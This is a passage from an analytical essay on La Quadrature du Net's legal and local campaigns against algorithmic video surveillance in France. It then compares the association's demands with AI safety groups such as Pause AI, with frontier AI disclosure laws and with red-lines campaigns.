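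An earlier victory came in February 2020, when the administrative court in Marseille annulled the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region's plan to test facial recognition at two high schools. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance*, an index of its campaigns, lists a "first success against facial recognition" in that month. In its 2024 booklet, the association says that it and local groups succeeded in banning the technology from the region's high schools. This claim goes further than the ruling, which stopped one planned trial.

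The Marseille court rejected the association's challenge to AVS. The association appealed in August 2023, but the case lapsed when the city's contract expired. Time is a problem in such cases. The Orléans case took more than two and a half years and the Moirans case almost three and a half, which is long enough for a trial of the technology to finish or a contract to run out.

### Local groups

La Quadrature du Net describes local action as the most relevant and concrete way to oppose AVS. Towns own many of the cameras and decide whether to buy software for them, and residents can confront a mayor more easily than a minister. The association also favors local action because it says its national work with groups such as the LDH and Amnesty International has had limited success, which it blames on exhausted democratic institutions and the dominance of authoritarian ideas.

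Local Technopolice groups make CADA requests, read council minutes and organise walks to map cameras. They also write to elected officials and hold exhibitions, film screenings and festivals. During the Olympic trial, the association's "No AVS in my city" campaign urged residents to question their councillors. Groups often connect surveillance with another local cause. In Marseille they link it to gentrification, and in Grenoble to a campaign against a microchip factory.

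The association credits local groups with several successes, but the evidence for them varies. Court rulings confirm the results in Orléans, Moirans and the high schools. The booklet also says that campaigners got street microphones removed in Saint-Étienne, but it does not explain why the city gave them up. It mentions Foix, Marcillac-Vallon and Putanges-le-Lac as small towns where residents rose up against new cameras, but that does not show that they stopped them. In Marcillac-Vallon the association supported a legal challenge to the cameras, and the Conseil d'État dismissed it in June 2024.

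The network is growing slowly. The Olympic campaign led to new groups in Lyon and the Paris area, though the association admitted that it found it hard to mobilise people on the ground. Its annual report for 2025 lists established groups in Marseille, Brussels, Montpellier and the Paris area, and emerging ones in Grenoble, Brest, Forcalquier, Lyon, Arles and Bordeaux. The 2024 booklet had already listed Forcalquier as a working collective, which suggests that some groups struggle to last.

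La Quadrature du Net now wants the local groups to become as autonomous as possible so that the movement can spread. The groups met several times in 2025 and planned a joint weekend in early 2026 to start building an independent network. This makes sense for a small association whose staff cannot follow every council in France. But local groups have little influence over facial recognition on police phones or AVS in railway stations, because town councils control neither.

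### Parliament

By 2024 La Quadrature du Net had come to expect less from Parliament. It had found political decisions so hard to influence that it put most of its work on the Olympic trial into a public campaign, hoping to start a wider protest movement. It still took part in parliamentary hearings.

La Quadrature du Net also sends deputies detailed briefings on bills. Its *Note sur la proposition de loi* (2025), sent to the law committee of the Assemblée nationale on 4 March, opposed an entire bill against drug trafficking. The association argued that the bill's surveillance measures went far beyond drug crime and undermined the separation of powers. Among other things, the bill threatened encrypted messaging and let investigators remotely activate connected devices to spy on their users.

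The campaign brought these dangers to the attention of the press, but Parliament adopted most of the measures that the association opposed. The association admits that the effort also left it no resources to campaign against the transport bill, which the government was using to seek an extension of the AVS trial. It has since developed a faster and cheaper type of campaign for such bills, whose name translates as "another shit law". Its first assessment was that these campaigns attract as much attention as its traditional ones. They may help when several bills arrive together, although Parliament passed the drug trafficking law despite the attention that campaign received.

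The association's demand has reached Parliament at least once, when deputies from La France insoumise, a left-wing party, proposed an amendment to ban AVS permanently and cited La Quadrature du Net in support. The ban did not become law. The association can supply sympathetic deputies with arguments, but they need a majority to pass a ban.

Parliamentary work can also help in court. An article in an early version of the transport bill would have allowed SNCF and RATP to run AVS on recordings when investigators asked for footage. The law committee removed it. In the Moirans case, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh used the proposal as evidence that legislators knew existing law did not allow such searches.

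The association also claims success in changing the vocabulary, saying that journalists and even politicians have adopted its term "algorithmic video surveillance" in place of the industry's "smart video protection". This seems half true, since the title of the senators' May 2026 bill to extend the technology across France uses "vidéoprotection algorithmique", which combines the association's "algorithmic" with the industry's "video protection".

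## Comparison with AI safety and AI governance

La Quadrature du Net wants algorithmic video surveillance (AVS) banned outright, but for AI as a whole it demands democratic control and "a drastic limitation of its uses". This puts the group closer to people who want to regulate AI than its campaign against surveillance suggests, although it distrusts most of the rules they have written so far.

### Hiatus and the case against AI at large

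The association took this wider position through Hiatus, a coalition "against AI and its world", which it launched just before the French government's AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than twenty organisations took part, according to the version of the coalition's appeal published in Le Monde, *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025). The first signatories of Hiatus' *L’IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025) include the LDH, unions of magistrates, lawyers and teachers, the campaign group Attac and L'Atelier Paysan, which works with farmers. Many of them do not focus on digital technology.

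*Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (La Quadrature du Net, 2025), the English version of the coalition's manifesto, argues that AI depends on data, capital and natural resources amassed by technology multinationals and the military-industrial complex. The coalition says that AI intensifies the exploitation of workers in poorer countries, worsens discrimination, strips people of skills and accompanies austerity in public services. It also calls Europe's attempt to catch up with the United States and China absurd, since the race is probably lost. But the signatories accept that some applications might serve the public interest, so they demand less than their slogan suggests.

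La Quadrature du Net's *It’s not AI, it’s state-of-the-art exploitation*, an appeal for donations for 2025, connects AI in general with AVS. Promoters of AI point to software that detects cancer, just as promoters of AVS point to a lost girl whom cameras and facial recognition find within minutes. The association argues that in both cases the appealing example hides other uses. This is a fair warning against judging a technology by its best use, but the association's own example, the Israeli army's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, is a worst-case use and no more representative.

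During 2025 the Hiatus coalition campaigned against a bill on "economic simplification" that would have made it easier to build large data centres for AI. The bill had stalled by the time La Quadrature du Net wrote its annual report. The association considered the coalition's launch a success but decided to let it become more autonomous. Hiatus could then take up questions outside the association's priorities, while the association worked out its own doctrine on AI. The association had not yet decided whether to fill its vacant post on AI.

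The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer, in *Faut-il critiquer l’IA ?* (2025), generally agrees with the signatories but thinks their appeal gives AI too large a role. Governments imposed digital technology without much regard for human rights long before ChatGPT, and they damaged public services by moving procedures online. Bortzmeyer argues that treating AI as a break with the past repeats the claim of its most enthusiastic promoters, and that "AI" is mainly a marketing term with no precise definition.

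The first criticism is a little unfair, since the manifesto places AI in half a century of computerisation. The criticism about definition is stronger, because a court would struggle to tell whether a country had drastically limited "AI", though it could tell whether a town was using software to analyse people for the police.

Neither Hiatus's manifesto nor La Quadrature du Net's essay mentions human extinction or the loss of human control over advanced AI, but this does not mean that either group rejects those fears. Hiatus comes closest when it warns in the manifesto that society is handing crucial functions in healthcare and education to AI without knowing what will follow.

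### Surveillance that works and AI that escapes control

The AI safety community consists of researchers and campaigners mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), an issue of the journal of the Belgian economic research group GRESEA, contrasts Pause AI, one of this community's campaigns, with Le Mouton numérique, a French collective that signed the Hiatus manifesto. The issue does not include La Quadrature du Net in the comparison. Applying the comparison to La Quadrature is an interpretation from outside the source, based on what each group fears, whom it targets, what instruments it prefers and how it deals with companies and the state.

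Pause AI's president, the former AI researcher Maxime Fournes, worries about people misusing AI and about its unplanned effects on society, but most of all about accidents. Fournes argues that developers do not fully understand what their systems have learned and that more powerful systems are harder to control. Briefcam in Moirans presents almost the reverse problem, since it did what the police wanted. In AI safety research, "alignment" means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Better alignment would not have helped the people filmed in Moirans, since La Quadrature du Net objects to the aim itself.

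Fournes says that AI safety researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 30% on average, and that even a tenth of that would justify an unprecedented response. Fournes gives no source for the average, and people who already fear disaster are more likely to enter the field. But the argument requires only a small probability, because the loss would be total. La Quadrature du Net's case against AVS does not depend on such an estimate, since towns have already bought the software.

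Some digital rights campaigners suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril compares these companies with the cigarette makers who responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that the AI industry instead floods the debate with possible future risks. Fournes had already answered a similar charge, telling GRESEA that independent researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom developed the arguments about extinction, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely stopped making these arguments in public because they were bad publicity.

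Both sides may be partly right. Hugues Bersini, a Brussels computer scientist interviewed in the same issue, shares the alarm about losing control and thinks companies exploit that alarm. Kayser-Bril's employer, AlgorithmWatch, said in a 2025 position paper that it took long-term risks seriously, but that "superintelligence" received too much attention in governance debates.

Fournes makes a better objection to working only on present harms, which is that regulators will always be late. In early 2026 Fournes said that the length of tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every four to seven months. By November the evaluator METR put the figure at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. French regulators were late with Briefcam, but mostly because of secrecy and slow enforcement rather than fast technical progress.

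### Town halls and laboratories

La Quadrature du Net can use CADA requests and lawsuits against a town, but nobody can use them to get safety tests from OpenAI through CADA, because it is a private American company. Researchers who want to examine an unreleased model usually need its developer's permission. This helps explain why many people in AI safety cooperate with companies whose work they consider dangerous, while La Quadrature du Net takes public authorities to court. Cooperation gives researchers access to the models, but also gives the companies some control over what the researchers see.

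Even Pause AI, which campaigns against the AI laboratories' main goal, tries to look respectable to the state. Fournes told GRESEA that the group bans members who joke about destroying data centres, partly because the Senate and European deputies would not meet a group associated with sabotage.

The two campaigns want to regulate different features of a system. Fournes wants developers to obtain permission before training any model above a set amount of computing power, and independent evaluators to test models before release. Fournes criticises the AI Act for sorting systems by use rather than by how powerful they are, because one powerful model can write poems or help design a cyberattack.

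La Quadrature du Net judges algorithms only by their use, so its ban covers police software but not traffic counters. A limit on computing power would probably not affect AVS, and a ban on police use would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous general model. Pause AI's alternative of directing research towards specialised systems could even help AVS vendors, whose products are specialised. Fournes wants older kinds of algorithm, such as scoring systems, to be public and open to audit, but La Quadrature du Net would not accept that as enough for algorithms the police use.

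### What the frontier AI laws require

The AI governance community designs laws, standards, audits and institutions for the development and use of AI. Several recent American laws on frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most powerful models, rely heavily on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

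La Quadrature du Net's complaint about self-assessment under the AI Act would partly apply here too, because a laboratory that must publish a safety framework still writes it. Incident reports are less open to this objection, since the law sets the deadline and an employee who knows of a failure can report it. Annual independent audits answer the complaint more directly, and Illinois will also require them from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

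State audits of AVS would not satisfy the association, because an auditor could confirm that the software follows people accurately and residents would still be under surveillance. Self-regulation also suits police software less than it suits accident prevention. A laboratory has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, even if competition pushes it to take risks. An AVS vendor and its police customers both want the surveillance, so neither has much reason to limit it.

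Disclosure would still help the association. A law requiring towns to publish what software they use would have spared it much of the work in Moirans.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is much easier to criticize as self-regulation. The signatories, who include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) shows that people within AI safety make this criticism too.

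### AI safety campaigns for prohibition

Many people in AI safety want more than disclosure. In October 2025, scientists, religious leaders, politicians and artists called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

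Pause AI similarly wants work towards human-level general AI to resume only after developers show that they can verify a system's aims and governments settle who would control it. It would leave existing systems running in the meantime.

A pause on AI development is a conditional ban that better evidence of safety could end, so a campaigner for one could change position after a technical breakthrough without being inconsistent. La Quadrature du Net's proposed ban on algorithmic video surveillance (AVS) has no such condition, because better software would not answer the association's main objection.

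The campaign for AI "red lines" is closer to the association's subject. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, has the support of more than 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations. It warns of engineered pandemics and the loss of meaningful human control, but also of systematic human rights violations. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that examples of possible bans include using AI to launch nuclear weapons and to carry out mass surveillance. Several signatories have worked for AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Baidu.

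A ban on mass surveillance might or might not cover AVS. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* explains that the red lines campaign offers examples to guide negotiations rather than a definitive list of prohibitions. A government could agree to ban mass surveillance and then say that the ban does not cover software that detects abandoned bags without identifying anyone. La Quadrature du Net may find allies in the campaign, but it would still have to persuade them that such software is mass surveillance.

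### Digital rights groups that want bans and rules

The digital rights movement is also divided. Statewatch (2021) published a joint letter that asked the EU to prohibit or legally restrict biometric mass surveillance, and also asked for impact assessments and software transparency. Global Partners Digital (2026) called for enforceable red lines on biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and for more monitoring funds.

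A coalition of digital, human rights and social justice groups spent three years working on the AI Act. In AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition claims credit for persuading lawmakers to require fundamental rights impact assessments and to make public authorities register their use of high-risk systems. The named contributors include staff of Amnesty International and European Digital Rights (EDRi). La Quadrature du Net takes part in EDRi's working groups but is not named as a contributor.

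The coalition is nearly as critical of the Act as La Quadrature du Net. Police and migration authorities do not have to publish their assessments, and nobody has to consult the people a system affects. The Act exempts systems used solely for national security. It also lets European companies export systems they are banned from selling in the EU, a serious gap for anyone worried about French sales of facial recognition abroad. The coalition nevertheless planned to get as much as possible from the Act and to write a guide to it for civil society.

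Article 19's *Red lines for AI* (2024) concludes that campaigners can combine calls for bans with other methods. Campaigns for bans on biometric surveillance are likely to benefit from parallel challenges elsewhere, including in court, and a moratorium may create an opening for a permanent ban. La Quadrature du Net already combines its campaign with lawsuits. It differs from the AI Act coalition mainly in refusing to help improve the rules for a technology it wants to prohibit.

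The collective Le Mouton numérique campaigns with La Quadrature du Net against the scoring algorithm that France's family benefits agency uses to choose whom to investigate, but it also raises a question about making the algorithm the target. It told GRESEA it fears that after a victory in court, the agency could go on investigating just as many people, with staff choosing them, and the press might lose interest in the victims.

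The danger is smaller with AVS, because the police do not have enough staff to follow everyone without it. But a ban on AVS would not stop officers from targeting homeless people or young people from working-class neighbourhoods, as they did before they had the software.

### When rules legitimise and when they limit

The best objection to La Quadrature du Net from the governance side is that regulators can act even when a ban lacks the votes. Deputies did not adopt the amendment to prohibit AVS permanently, but the AI Act coalition won some binding duties on public authorities. An organisation that refuses to negotiate over rules leaves others, including the police and vendors, to write them.

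La Quadrature du Net's best reply is that rules can legitimise what they permit. AlgorithmWatch and its partners in the AI Act coalition, which did negotiate, make the same complaint. They say that the Act's partial bans suggest some biometric mass surveillance is acceptable, and that the Act prepares the way for legal live facial recognition in public places. National parliaments would still have to pass laws allowing it, but they can now present those laws as following a European model.

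Which objection is stronger depends on what the authorities would do without the rules. Police and towns used Briefcam unchecked for years, so clear rules with inspections might have reduced the surveillance. But where courts had already stopped a practice because no law authorized it, as with drones and the Orléans microphones, new rules could only make things worse from the association's point of view.

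Frontier AI is closer to the Briefcam case. Laboratories already train powerful models without a special law permitting it, so a duty to publish safety plans or report incidents gives them no new power. A licence would be riskier by the association's reasoning, because a company could present it as official approval. But someone who wants superintelligence banned risks little by supporting incident reports in the meantime.
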